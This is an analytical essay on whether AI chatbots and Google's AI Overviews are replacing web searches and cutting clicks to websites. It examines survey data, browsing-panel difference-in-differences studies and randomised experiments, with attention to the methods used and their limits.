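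A biased panel can still reveal a trend if the bias stays the same, because subtracting one wave from the next largely cancels it. That is the argument for taking HigherVisibility's surveys seriously. The search-marketing agency asked 1,500 Americans a set of questions in February 2025 and asked another 1,500 the same questions in August. Goodwin reported in *ChatGPT, AI tools gain traction as Google Search slips* that Google's share of general information searches fell from 73% to 66.9%, while ChatGPT's rose from 4.1% to 12.5%. Daily use of AI tools rose from 14% to 29.2%.

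Chance alone would rarely move Google's figure by more than about 3 points in random samples of that size, but these samples were probably not random, so a change in who answered in August could have produced the 6-point fall. The figures for AI use are also too high, since HigherVisibility found 29.2% of people using AI daily half a year before Pew found 24% using chatbots daily.

A straight line through the only two waves would put ChatGPT's share at about 29% by August 2026, but YouGov's 16% suggests that it didn't get that high. In Orbit Media's survey, the share who "usually" use AI chat for research fell from 35% in 2025 to 28% in 2026, while the share who usually use search rose from 22% to 29%. Yet the preference for AI on quick factual lookups rose by 6 points in the same survey. Orbit Media trusts the questions about specific tasks more because they ask people to imagine a real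 case, and that seems right.

Pew is the safer guide to the direction of change. The share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Pew changed the question in between, from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. The new wording probably excludes some people who tried one and stopped, so the true rise may be slightly larger.

### Age and country

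Chatbot use varies more by age than by sex or party. In Pew's February survey, 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. About half of adults under 50 use them to search for information, compared with 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 20% of the oldest group. Upper-income adults are also more likely to use chatbots than lower-income adults (66% versus 41%).

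AI use for looking things up drops most after age 50, and the youngest adults are not always the heaviest users. In Bain's survey, 42% of both Gen Z and millennials mostly or always use search engines, compared with 55% of Gen X and 76% of baby boomers. When YouGov asked British adults where they first turn for health information, 13% of millennials named an AI tool, compared with 10% of Gen Z and 3% of baby boomers.

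Older people get AI answers mainly from search engines. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans aged 65 and over read AI summaries, almost twice as many as look things up with a chatbot. A forecast based only on chatbot use would miss much of this group's use of AI answers.

Differences between countries are larger still. In YouGov's 2026 survey of 19 markets, the United States had the lowest rate of AI-assisted search, at 48%, followed by Britain at 54%. India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates each had 89%. The ranking is plausible, but the size of the gap is doubtful. The percentages cover only people who search online, and in countries where many people are offline, an online sample probably over-represents young, educated city dwellers.

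The Reuters Institute found the same regional pattern for news. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% across its markets in a year, with most of the growth in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% called AI their main source of news, so for now most people who get news from chatbots use them alongside other sources.

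### Trust and checking

Surveys find that people trust search engines far more than chatbots. In YouGov's American survey, 70% of online searchers trust information from a search engine and 28% trust information from an AI assistant. The British figures are 77% and 31%.

Such averages include many people who have never used the product. Among Britons who search with AI, trust is higher, at 49%. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed 2,092 AI search users in September 2025 and found that 47% trusted the results to a reasonable or great extent. The three surveys asked different questions, but in each about half of users trusted what they got. Users may be more trusting than non-users because experience builds trust or because trusting people sign up first, and a single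 survey can't separate the two explanations.

Low trust doesn't stop people from using AI. YouGov found that 48% use AI for search and 28% trust it. If both figures describe the same group of American searchers, at least 20% of that group use AI for search without saying they trust it. Trust in AI summaries is also limited. Pew Research Center found that in August 2025, 53% of Americans who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% had a lot.

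What people say they do after an AI answer is harder to interpret. Among Americans who use AI for search, 22% told YouGov they most often click the links, 16% compare the answer with other apps and 17% typically stop there. Among daily users, 33% click the links, but the share who stop is also 17%. This doesn't support Search Engine Journal's conclusion that the heaviest users are the least likely to treat an AI answer as the end of the search.

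The Reuters Institute's figures again depend on which group is counted. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. Since only 9% use chatbots for news at all, about four in nine of those users claim to click through regularly. That seems high, and people tend to overstate how often they check sources. In Clear Spark's survey, whose panel was full of AI enthusiasts, only 17.4% of AI users said they always verify. People have reason to check, since 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew that they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

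### From 42% of people to a share of questions

If we know only that 42% of adults use a chatbot to search for information, we need three more inputs to calculate what share of questions go to chatbots.

The first assumption is about how often people use chatbots. Pew asked chatbot users how often they use one for any purpose, and the calculation assumes that the 42 in 100 American adults who look things up with a chatbot follow the same pattern. It also requires assigning numbers to answers such as "almost constantly".

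| Pew's answer | People among the 42 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost constantly | 3.4 | 5 a day | 10 a day | 20 a day |
| Several times a day | 10.5 | 3 a day | 4 a day | 6 a day |
| About once a day | 6.7 | 1 a day | 1 a day | 1 a day |
| Several times a week | 8.4 | 3 a week | 4 a week | 5 a week |
| Less often | 13.0 | 1 a month | 2 a month | 1 a week |
| Total uses per day | 42 | 59 | 88 | 145 |

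The next step is to estimate the share of those uses that are attempts to find something out. The low value is 30%, which Orbit Media attributes to OpenAI. The high value is 60%, because about half of all ChatGPT messages ask for information or advice, and the share must be somewhat higher among people who look things up at all. The middle value is 45%. Each use counts as one question.

The last input is how many questions the 100 adults ask search engines each day. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) reports 3 billion Google searches a month in the UK, or nearly two a day for each of roughly 55 million adults. The calculation uses a middle value of 200 questions a day, a low value of 100 because one question can take several searches, and a high value of 300 in case Americans search more.

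If every input takes its middle value, the 42 people ask chatbots about 40 questions a day, and the chatbot share is 40 / (40 + 200), or 17%.

| What varies | Chatbots' share of questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all inputs in the middle) | 17% |
| Only how often people use chatbots | 12% to 25% |
| Only how many uses are lookups | 12% to 21% |
| Only how many questions go to search engines | 12% to 28% |
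| All three at once | 6% to 47% |

The same survey answer could therefore mean that chatbots handle one question in seventeen or almost one in two. Pew's 1.6-point margin of error accounts for almost none of that range. These figures also understate the full AI share, because many of the 200 searches end in an AI Overview.

Of the 42 people, the 14 who use chatbots several times a day or more account for 86% of all uses in the middle case, and the 13 who use them "less often" account for 1%. If those 13 gave up chatbots, the headline figure would drop from 42% to 29%, but the share of questions would hardly change. If the 14 doubled their use, the share of questions would rise sharply and the headline figure would stay at 42%.

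Outside data can narrow the range. Graphite estimates that there were 5.4 billion US chatbot sessions a month at the end of 2025, or about 68 a day per 100 adults. Scaling the table's low column up from the 42 to all 49 chatbot users gives 69, compared with 103 for the middle column and 169 for the high column. Keeping frequency at its low value narrows the range to between 6% and 26%. Actual use is probably a little above the low column, because Graphite's estimate leaves out Copilot and Meta AI, which 17% and 14% of Americans use.

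## Testing whether chatbot users search less

A survey can show that someone looks things up with ChatGPT, but not how often they would have used Google without it. Browsing records come closer, because researchers can follow the same household for months before and after it starts using a chatbot. Three teams have done this with data from Comscore, which records web browsing on the desktop computers of American households. One team found that households searched less after starting to use a chatbot, and another found that they briefly searched more. The third found a rise followed by a large fall, but no detectable overall change in a second test.

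The records hold the address and time of every page a computer loads. The address of a search results page usually includes the query, but the address of a ChatGPT page doesn't include the prompt. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a particular prompt replaced a search, and have to infer displacement from the number of searches.

### Comparing adopters with later adopters

Economists call the method staggered difference-in-differences. Households adopt at different times (hence "staggered"), and the result is the difference between two changes.

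1. Define adoption. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, used the first of three weeks in a row with at least one chatbot visit, and the other two teams adopted the same rule.
2. Group households by the week in which they adopted.
3. For each group, take the average number of searches in a later week and subtract the average in the week before adoption.
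4. Do the same, for the same two weeks, with households that haven't adopted yet but will.
5. Subtract the second change from the first.
6. Average the results over all groups that are equally many weeks past adoption.

For households that adopt in week g, the effect in a later week t is

effect(g, t) = [A(t) − A(g − 1)] − [W(t) − W(g − 1)]

where A is the average number of searches among the adopters and W the average among households still waiting to adopt in week t.

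Suppose adopters made 35 searches in the week before they took up ChatGPT and 30 a week five months later, a fall of 5. Over the same months, the waiting households went from 33 searches a week to 35. The adopters would presumably also have made 2 more without ChatGPT, so the estimated effect is a fall of 7 searches a week.

The main assumption, known as parallel trends, is that without chatbots, both groups' searches would have risen or fallen by the same amount, even if one group searched more to begin with. Households that adopt chatbots later are a better comparison than people who never adopt them, who may differ in many other ways.

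Nobody can observe how much adopters would have searched without chatbots, but researchers can check whether the groups' searching followed the same trend before adoption. They do this by running the same calculation for the earlier weeks, when the effect should be zero. If the gap between the groups keeps widening in those weeks, the comparison may be unreliable. Finding no widening gap is reassuring, but a small or noisy sample can easily hide one.

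### When people adopt because their needs change

The method controls for anything that affects all households alike, such as Christmas, but not for other changes in a household's life around the time it starts using a chatbot.

Suppose a man learns in May that his father has Parkinson's disease. He reads about it on Google every evening, and in the same week he tries ChatGPT. The waiting households had no similar reason to search more, so the calculation counts his extra searches as an effect of ChatGPT. If the diagnosis came two weeks before he tried ChatGPT, the calculation makes the opposite error. His searches were already unusually high in the week before adoption, so as they return to normal over the summer, the calculation shows a fall that ChatGPT did not cause.

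The three-week rule also introduces a distortion, because a household qualifies only if somebody uses the computer in all three weeks. Padilla and colleagues looked at email, shopping and news sites, which the chatbots of the time could hardly replace. Page requests to those sites rose by 148 a week in the first three weeks, from an average of 649, so the team adjusted its search estimates for activity on those sites.

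### A fall after about 20 weeks

Padilla and colleagues studied ChatGPT's first year, from November 2022 to the autumn of 2023. From a panel of about 1.2 million users, they kept the 74,940 who were active every month, 2,041 of whom adopted a chatbot. According to UCLA Anderson Review, this could be ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard. At the time, almost no version of these chatbots could search the web.

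Before adopting a chatbot, these households averaged 32.7 searches a week. In the first three weeks after adopting, they made 18.4 more than expected from the comparison, and from week 3 to week 19 there was no detectable difference. From week 20 to week 47 they made 7.1 fewer, a drop equal to 21.7% of their average before adopting.

The estimated 21.7% fall has a standard error of 3.5 searches, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 43%. Without the adjustment for email, shopping and news, the estimated fall is 9.7 searches, or 30%. The adjustment removes about a quarter of that fall, which suggests that some adopters were using their home computers less overall.

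Searches that included a question word fell by 33%, and long queries by 37%. The team concluded that purely navigational searches, such as typing "reddit" to get to Reddit, did not decline, which makes sense for chatbots that offered no links. But these searches fell by an estimated 0.24 a week from an average of 0.8, or 30%, and people made so few of them that the fall could be either real or chance. There is decent evidence that informational searches fell, but only weak evidence that navigational ones did not.

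The team's best argument against a hidden cause is that searching did not fall until five months after people adopted chatbots, when it dropped by a fifth. A hidden cause would have to start at the time of adoption and take just as long to affect searching, which a new job or an illness rarely does.

If ChatGPT caused the fall in searches, the 20-week delay before it appeared also needs explaining. Musolff (2026) raised this question in *Discussion of the Consumer Search Session*, comments prepared for a Federal Trade Commission conference. Padilla and colleagues think it takes people time to learn which questions a chatbot can answer.

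Musolff also noted that 2,041 adopters out of 74,940 is only about 3%, while Pew found that 18% of Americans had used ChatGPT by July 2023. The panel covers only desktop computers, and the rule of three weeks in a row is strict, so some of the "waiting" households were probably already using ChatGPT on a phone or at work. If their searching at home had begun to fall, the comparison understates the effect.

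### Does the length of the window explain the disagreement?

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, also used Comscore's desktop records but reached a different conclusion. They studied 4,394 people who adopted a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024. Searching rose around adoption and then gradually declined, but by weeks 8 to 12 the estimates were too noisy to show whether it had fallen below its starting level. The number of different websites people visited rose immediately and stayed higher. The researchers interpret this as a sign that chatbots can complement search, but acknowledge that people may start using a chatbot when they have a complicated task to research.

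Musolff compared the two papers and suggested that the difference may come from how long each team followed people, which was 12 weeks for Gholami and colleagues and 47 weeks for Padilla and colleagues.

This explanation works for searching. If Padilla and colleagues had stopped after 12 weeks, they would have reported an early spike followed by no detectable change. A Semrush study described in MBI Deep Dives' *Beyond the "Search" Box* followed Americans for only 90 days after they began using ChatGPT in early 2025. Their Google sessions rose from 10.5 to 12.6 a week in that period.

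Timing explains less of the disagreement about websites. Padilla and colleagues found that page requests to sites outside the 500 largest fell by 26% after week 20, whereas Gholami and colleagues found that people visited more sites. Timing may account for part of this, but the first study counted page requests and the second counted sites. Someone who used to read twenty pages across five small sites and now reads one page on each of ten visits twice as many sites but reads half as many pages.

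The teams' comparison groups probably differed too. Adopters account for only 158,000 of the 1.77 million weekly records in Gholami and colleagues' sample. Most of the rest presumably come from people who did not adopt in that period, whom Padilla and colleagues left out. Gholami and colleagues also used an older form of the calculation, in which households that have already adopted can serve as comparisons for those that adopt later. This can bias the results when the effect changes over time. But Padilla and colleagues got largely the same answer when they tried the older form on their own data, so it is unlikely to be the main reason the teams' results differ.

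Following the same 4,394 people for longer would settle much of this. Gholami and colleagues have Comscore data through the end of 2024, enough to track even the last adopters for almost a year after adoption.

They also compared weeks when people used chatbots more with weeks when the same people used them less. People made about 6.6 more searches in a week with one chatbot visit than in a week with none. This is weak evidence about displacement, because people who have a lot to find out in a given week will use both more.

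Their other data set is more informative about individual sessions. It covers 308 Chrome users, recruited mainly through Facebook advertisements from May 2025, whose browser extension recorded the full text of pages. Chatbot users used a chatbot in only about 8% of their browsing sessions. In sessions that included both tools, Gholami and colleagues found that 60% of the switches after which the person never went back were from the search engine to the chatbot, and 40% were the other way. Some people evidently start a task on Google and finish it in a chatbot, though a one-way switch can also mean that they had moved on to a different task.

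### The same method on newer data

Musolff suggested extending the first study to 2024 and 2025, by which time chatbots had become much better at looking things up. Shi and colleagues in effect did this by applying the design of Padilla and colleagues to ChatGPT users in a panel of 45,386 households, from October 2024 to July 2025.

| | Padilla and colleagues | Gholami and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
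|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption dates | December 2022 to December 2023 | August 2023 to January 2024 | Late October 2024 to July 2025 |
| Adopters | 2,041 | 4,394 | 1,008 |
| Searches a week before adoption | 32.7 | Not given | 35.3 |
| First weeks | +18.4 (weeks 0–2) | Rise | +8.8 (weeks 0–3) |
| Next months | −0.3 (weeks 3–19) | Decline, too noisy to measure (to week 12) | −5.7 (weeks 4–19) |
| Later | −7.1 (weeks 20–47) | Not followed | −13.8 (weeks 20–30) |

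The last figure is a fall of 39%. The pattern is the same as in the 2022–23 result, but the decline is larger and starts earlier. The early rise appears in all three data sets and is the least informative result about displacement, because it comes when households are busiest.

The 39% estimate is based on less evidence than the panel's size would imply. It depends on 1,008 adopters, and mostly on the 366 who started before 5 February 2025, because almost nobody who started later had reached week 20 when the data ended. The plausible range is about 13% to 65%.

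Households that started on or after 5 February, when ChatGPT Search opened to everyone, cut their searching sooner. Their searches were down by 14.8 a week in weeks 4 to 19, while earlier adopters' searches had hardly changed. This could mean that ChatGPT replaces more searches when it can search the web itself. However, the later group shrinks quickly, from 597 households at week 0 to 54 at week 19. When Shi and colleagues included only households they could follow for the full period, the gap between the groups over weeks 0 to 19 narrowed from 12.8 searches a week to 7.5, which is no longer clearly different from zero.

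The delay that puzzled Musolff may have occurred because ChatGPT became more useful in spring 2025, not because households needed 20 weeks to learn anything. Households that adopted at the end of October 2024 reached week 20 in mid-March 2025, when those that adopted in early February were past week 4. Both groups therefore cut their searching in the same months, between March and July 2025. Difference-in-differences would not remove this effect, because it removes events that affect everyone, and an improvement in ChatGPT affects only the households that already use it.

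By early July 2025, the waiting group had shrunk to 45 households that were about to take up ChatGPT. If people search more in the weeks before they try a chatbot, these households' searches were rising, and the adopters would seem to be cutting back by comparison even if they weren't. The test of the weeks before adoption found no sign of such a rise, but it could have missed one with groups this small.

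Data from two teams, covering different years and generations of chatbots, show less searching than expected after about five months. The size of the drop, whether 10% or 50%, is much less certain.

### A date that households didn't choose

The second test by Shi and colleagues relies on a change OpenAI made on 5 February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT Search to people without an account. Households that had been using ChatGPT without an account gained web search that day, and the timing was unrelated to anything in their own lives.

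The team compared 945 such households with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT, covering the 18 weeks before the change and the 25 weeks after it. Gemini users are a sensible comparison because they too had already tried an AI assistant.

ChatGPT use rose by 0.12 sessions a week. The estimated change in searching was zero, plus or minus about 3.7 searches a week.

The average combines two changes that roughly cancel out. Among households that had made 18.5 or fewer searches a week, searching fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%. Among heavier searchers it rose by 2.9, though that increase could easily be due to chance. The groups may differ because they search for different things. Light searchers' clicks went more often to online tools, such as a maths solver, and to brands' own websites, and ChatGPT might be able to do the calculation or describe the product. Heavy searchers' clicks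 went more often to social media, including YouTube and Reddit, and a written answer can't replace watching a video.

The extra ChatGPT use looks far too small to have caused the 36% fall in searches among light searchers. These households gained 0.11 ChatGPT sessions a week, about one every nine weeks, and lost 3.7 searches a week, or 34 for every additional session. Perhaps the sessions they already had began to replace more searches once ChatGPT could look things up. The session count is also least reliable for them, because it relies on a trace that conversations without an account rarely leave. If neither explains the gap, the fall is partly chance. Shi and colleagues chose the split between light and heavy searchers after comparing alternatives, and they call the statistical inference exploratory. When they used all 18 earlier weeks as the baseline, instead of just the last one, the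 fall was 2.8 searches, or roughly 27%.

The overall zero is consistent with the 39% because the adoption study measures what happens when a household starts using ChatGPT every week, while the February test measures the effect of giving one more feature to occasional users without accounts. Gemini may also have been replacing some of its own users' searches, in which case the zero means only that ChatGPT Search replaced no more searches than Gemini did.

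### How a 9.4% fall disappeared

An earlier draft by Shi and colleagues, *Answering Without Referring*, published in July 2026, had a different result. It used all three dates on which OpenAI widened access to ChatGPT Search, in October and December 2024 and in February 2025. It compared 3,882 households that gained access with households that had used neither ChatGPT nor Claude. Weekly searches by the households that gained access fell by 3.1, or 9.4%, and by 17.0% after twenty weeks.

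Trade publications reported the 9.4% figure widely, so it will probably keep circulating. PPC Land's *Wider ChatGPT Search access cuts traditional search 9.4%, study finds* described the data as covering more than 45,000 households, but that is the size of the whole panel, not the group that gained access.

The comparison group was the weak point, because households that use ChatGPT differ from households that have never used an AI assistant, and their searching may change for different reasons. For example, if AI users were already moving more of their browsing to their phones in 2025, a comparison with non-users would make that shift look like an effect of ChatGPT Search.

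When the draft compared December's newly eligible households with people who were already using ChatGPT without an account, the fall after twenty weeks was 8.2% instead of 17.0%. Even this comparison has a flaw, because the second group got ChatGPT Search seven weeks later, and from then on both groups had it.

The November version used Gemini users instead of non-users as the comparison group, and the overall fall disappeared. The new comparison group probably explains much of this, but not necessarily all of it, because the team also dropped the October and December dates and tightened its rule for who counts as using ChatGPT without an account.

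Findings about particular kinds of website were just as fragile. Search Engine Journal reported from the draft that clicks from search engines fell 32.8% for academic sites and 26.5% for reference sites. In the November version, the estimate for reference sites is a 39.5% fall measured against the last week before the change, but a 1.5% rise measured against all 18 earlier weeks combined.

The same team produced estimates of 9.4%, zero and 39% from the same panel and the same ten months. The 39% figure comes from a different event, but the other two are estimates of nearly the same quantity. When reading a percentage from this kind of study, it is more important to know who was in the comparison group than how many households were in the panel.

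### What happens to clicks when a question moves

Shi and colleagues' click counts depend less on a comparison group than the rest of their research does. Between October 2024 and July 2025, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to at least one visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. They call this share referral incidence.

The two percentages use different units, but counting Google by session too would only widen the gap. Among sessions with no other classifiable browsing nearby, 55% of Google's led to an outside visit, compared with 3.9% of ChatGPT's. About 1.3% of individual ChatGPT messages led to an outside visit, though the data cover single messages well only for July 2025.

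Some of the gap exists because people use ChatGPT and Google for different tasks. Someone who wants a wedding speech has no reason to click a link. If only half of ChatGPT sessions were searches for information, and all the clicks came from that half, referral incidence for those sessions would be about 11%, still only a third of Google's figure.

The count also misses some visits that ChatGPT prompted. If someone reads about a hotel in ChatGPT and then types in its web address, the record shows no link to ChatGPT. If they look the hotel up on Google instead, the visit is credited to Google. Such searches may be common, since 79% of ChatGPT sessions had a visit to or from a search engine within half an hour before or after. Many of those visits will be unrelated, though, because people who use ChatGPT also search a great deal.

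When 100 ChatGPT questions replace 100 searches, the number that lead to a website drops from about 31 to between 5 and 11, not counting visits people make by other routes. If a household moved a fifth of its searches to ChatGPT this way, the number of its questions that lead to a website would fall by about 13% to 17%. That is a little less than the 20% fall in searches, because ChatGPT still sends some people to websites.

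### Bans, outages and random assignment

A ChatGPT outage would be a cleaner test than the chatbot's gradual adoption. If ChatGPT went down for six hours, the increase in Google searches during that time would show how many questions people take to Google when they can't ask ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement.

The closest thing to a test is a study of Italy, where the data protection authority's action led to a ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. The study also used Google data to track how people got around the ban, but it did not test whether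 they went back to searching.

Their results show why a ban is an awkward test of displacement. If people get around it within days, the comparison has to rely on a very short period, when many will postpone a question instead of taking it to Google. The increase in Google searches would then understate how much searching ChatGPT normally replaces.

Researchers could avoid these problems by randomly assigning access to chatbots and letting people otherwise behave as they liked. For example, they could pay a random half of a group of regular chatbot users to give up chatbots for two months and count everyone's searches on all devices. An experiment that assigns half the participants to ChatGPT and half to Google can compare what people learn, but it can't measure displacement, because the researchers choose which tool people use. Google has run the right kind of experiment on its own AI answers,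 but those experiments vary what Google shows, not whether people have a chatbot.

### From one household to all searches

Even a large fall per household may add up to little. In July 2025 about 7.9% of the panel's active households were visiting ChatGPT in a month, roughly the peak. If each of them cut its searching by 39%, the total would fall by

0.079 × 0.39 = 3.1%

If 40% of households used ChatGPT, the total would fall by 15.6%. About the same share of American adults told Pew that they look things up with a chatbot.

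This simple multiplication assumes that households with and without ChatGPT searched equally often to begin with. They probably didn't. Comscore recorded 61.5 million Google queries over the ten months, or about 7 a week for each active household. Adding Bing and Yahoo might bring that to 13, if Google's share of searches was the same as among the adopters of 2022–23. The households that took up ChatGPT had been making 35. So chatbot users seem to have searched two or three times as much as the average household, and the formula needs one more term:

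total fall = f × pr / (1 − p + pr)

Here p is the share of households using ChatGPT, f is the fall in each one's searches, and r is how many times as much they searched as other households before adopting it. When r is 1, the formula reduces to p × f.

| Households using ChatGPT | Total fall if they had searched as much as others (r = 1) | Total fall if they had searched 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
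| 3% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 7.9% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| 40% | 15.6% | 24.4% |

The table includes a 3% row because the 39% applies to households that used ChatGPT for at least three weeks in a row, and only 1,361 of the 45,386 households did. The 7.9% includes people who opened it once in the month. A total fall of 1% to 3% is therefore more plausible than 7% for the panel in 2025. As chatbots spread, new users will be more like everyone else, so r should move towards 1, and the bottom right cell is probably too high.

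A fall of this size among American desktop users is compatible with Google's report that its queries are growing worldwide.

The calculation leaves out phones, where most chatbot use and much searching take place. The effect there could be larger, because the ChatGPT app is as quick to open as a browser, or smaller, because many phone searches are for a nearby shop or a football score. The panel can't show which, or whether a household that seems to have stopped searching now searches on its phone instead.

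The remaining assumption is that ChatGPT caused the whole 39%. If half of it came from needs returning to normal after a busy period, the falls in the table would halve, to about 1.5% at 7.9% of households and 8% at 40%. With r at 1 and 40% of households, the plausible range of 13% to 65% gives a total fall of between 5% and 26%. Nearly all of that range comes from a few hundred households in 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users have roughly doubled since then.

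## Measuring what AI answers on the results page do to clicks

The household studies and Google's query total both miss people who search Google as often as ever but read its AI-written answer instead of opening a website, and the visits these people skip don't appear in any log.

Researchers can estimate how many visits websites lose to AI answers by hiding those answers from a random group of people. Agarwal and Sen did this in January and February 2026 for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). Over two weeks, participants who used Google as normal made 98 searches each, while those whose AI Overviews were hidden made 93, a difference well within what chance could produce. But people who saw overviews clicked through to outside websites 0.52 times per search, compared with 0.64 times for those who didn't.

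### How often an AI answer appears

*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports Similarweb's finding that an AI Overview appeared on 43% of US searches in mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. In Agarwal and Sen's study, participants triggered one on 42% of searches at the start of 2026.

Other estimates of how often AI overviews appear range from "20%+" of all searches, in SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), to 51.5% of the real users' queries tested in Grossman's *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). The share depends heavily on which searches are sampled. Longer queries and queries that start with a question word trigger overviews more often, so a sample full of one-word searches for a website's name will produce a low share.

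Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* reports that one tracker found AI overviews on 26% of brand-name searches on 1 September 2026 and on 82% by 29 September. People who search for a brand's name often want its website and will click the link even if an overview appears above it. Overviews could therefore spread to many more searches without a matching loss of clicks.

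AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users, but until recently it had a very small share of searches. SparkToro found that 0.34% of US searches moved into AI Mode between January and April 2026. Similarweb's figure for October, after the surge in follow-up questions, was much higher at 6.8%, though the two companies may not have counted quite the same thing.

AI Overviews and AI Mode are also merging. The marketing blog post *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* reports that since late August some overviews have opened automatically into a full answer like those in AI Mode, and that Google has confirmed this. The experiments below tested the shorter overviews.

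### Hiding AI Overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They all used Chrome on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks. For 374 of them, the extension also deleted every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the links up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the remaining 295 got AI Mode for every search.

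Because the extension noted where an overview would have appeared, the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without one.

| | Overviews shown as usual | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that trigger an overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **All other searches** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
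| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

On these figures, an overview cuts clicks by 38%. The bottom half of the table is a check on the method. Hiding overviews should make no difference to searches that never had one, and the small gaps there are within chance. Agarwal and Sen later reported a 39.8% fall in the revised results. Clicks on advertisements didn't change.

The 38% applies only where an overview appears. Spread over all searches, the loss is about 0.1 clicks per search, or 16%.

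These results also help to estimate how many questions Google's AI settles. Of every 100 searches, about 42 show an overview, and about 30 of those end without a visit to a website. Roughly 8 of those 30 would have led to a visit if the page had shown no overview. In some of the other 22 or so, people presumably read the overview where they would once have read the short extract under a link, which adds to the AI share but doesn't take a visit away from any website. In others, people found a phone number or gave up and searched again. Among these participants, Google's overviews therefore settled somewhere between 8 and 30 searches in 100.

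Nearly all the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Those searches averaged 0.32 clicks with the overview and 0.60 without it. Hiding overviews that appeared lower down made no difference to clicks. Moving overviews down might not restore the lost clicks, though, because Google chooses the position and may put overviews lower on searches where people want a website anyway.

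The effect was larger for participants over 37, the median age, than for younger ones. Surveys had suggested that older people get AI answers mainly through search engines, and this result suggests they also act on those answers.

Over 95% of participants in both groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. Both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take traffic from websites without measurably improving search. But the survey can't easily detect small benefits. If an overview saves someone twenty seconds, they may not remember it two weeks later, and people can't easily rate the loss of overviews if they didn't notice it.

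The study also leaves out phones, where most searches take place, and people who take paid surveys on a desktop computer may not search like everyone else. *AI in search reduces publisher referrals without improving user experience* (Wang, Gleason and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, which followed 1,100 American Chrome users for a week and also divided them into three groups. Hiding AI Overviews again raised clicks, and Liu estimates that in both studies overviews cut clicks by about 40% on searches where they appear.

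### Did the clicks fall because of the question?

Before these experiments, the best evidence came from a Pew Research Center study that compared searches with and without overviews in people's ordinary browsing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 900 US adults from March 2025, when 18% of searches produced an overview. People clicked a search result on 8% of pages with an overview and 15% of pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of pages. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one.

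A comparison like this can mislead because Google tends to show overviews for questions, and people who ask questions may rarely click anyway. Chapekis and colleagues still found a gap after accounting for each query's length and wording and each person's habits, but they rightly made no claim about cause.

The table above suggests that the type of question explains very little of the gap in clicks between searches with and without overviews, at least among Agarwal and Sen's participants. With overviews hidden, searches that would have triggered one averaged 0.61 clicks, nearly as many as the 0.66 for other searches.

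The click rates in the two studies differ much more than the percentage drops do. Pew counted a click only if the next page a person opened matched a link on the results page. It collected those results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches. Google's results change in that time, so Pew probably missed some real clicks. It may also have put some searches in the wrong group, if an overview appeared in April but not in March.

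### What happened to Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured how much traffic Wikipedia lost. Experiments on a thousand people can't show the loss for a single large website, but Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of visits from search engines to each article.

Google gave Americans AI Overviews by default in May 2024 but didn't start doing so in the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while the German edition's readers are mostly in Germany. So the study used difference-in-differences to compare 499,927 English articles with their German versions before and after May 2024.

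Monthly search visits to the average English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or 15.7%. Visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. The effect is the extra fall in English:

(3,559 / 4,222) / (557 / 624) = 0.945

This is a fall of about 5.5%, while a comparison with French gave 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of their study estimated about 15%, the figure that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites.

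A 5% fall looks small beside the experiments' 40%, but it averages over many people who saw no overviews. If 40% of the visits came from Americans, and an overview cut clicks by 40%, then overviews on about a third of Americans' searches would be enough to produce the whole fall:

0.40 × 0.34 × 0.40 = 5.4%

A third is more than the 18% Pew found for all searches in March 2025. But searches that lead to an encyclopedia often trigger overviews, and some English readers outside the United States also had overviews by late 2024. The two kinds of evidence are therefore reasonably consistent.

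If Americans took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did in 2024, though, part of the 5% belongs to ChatGPT.

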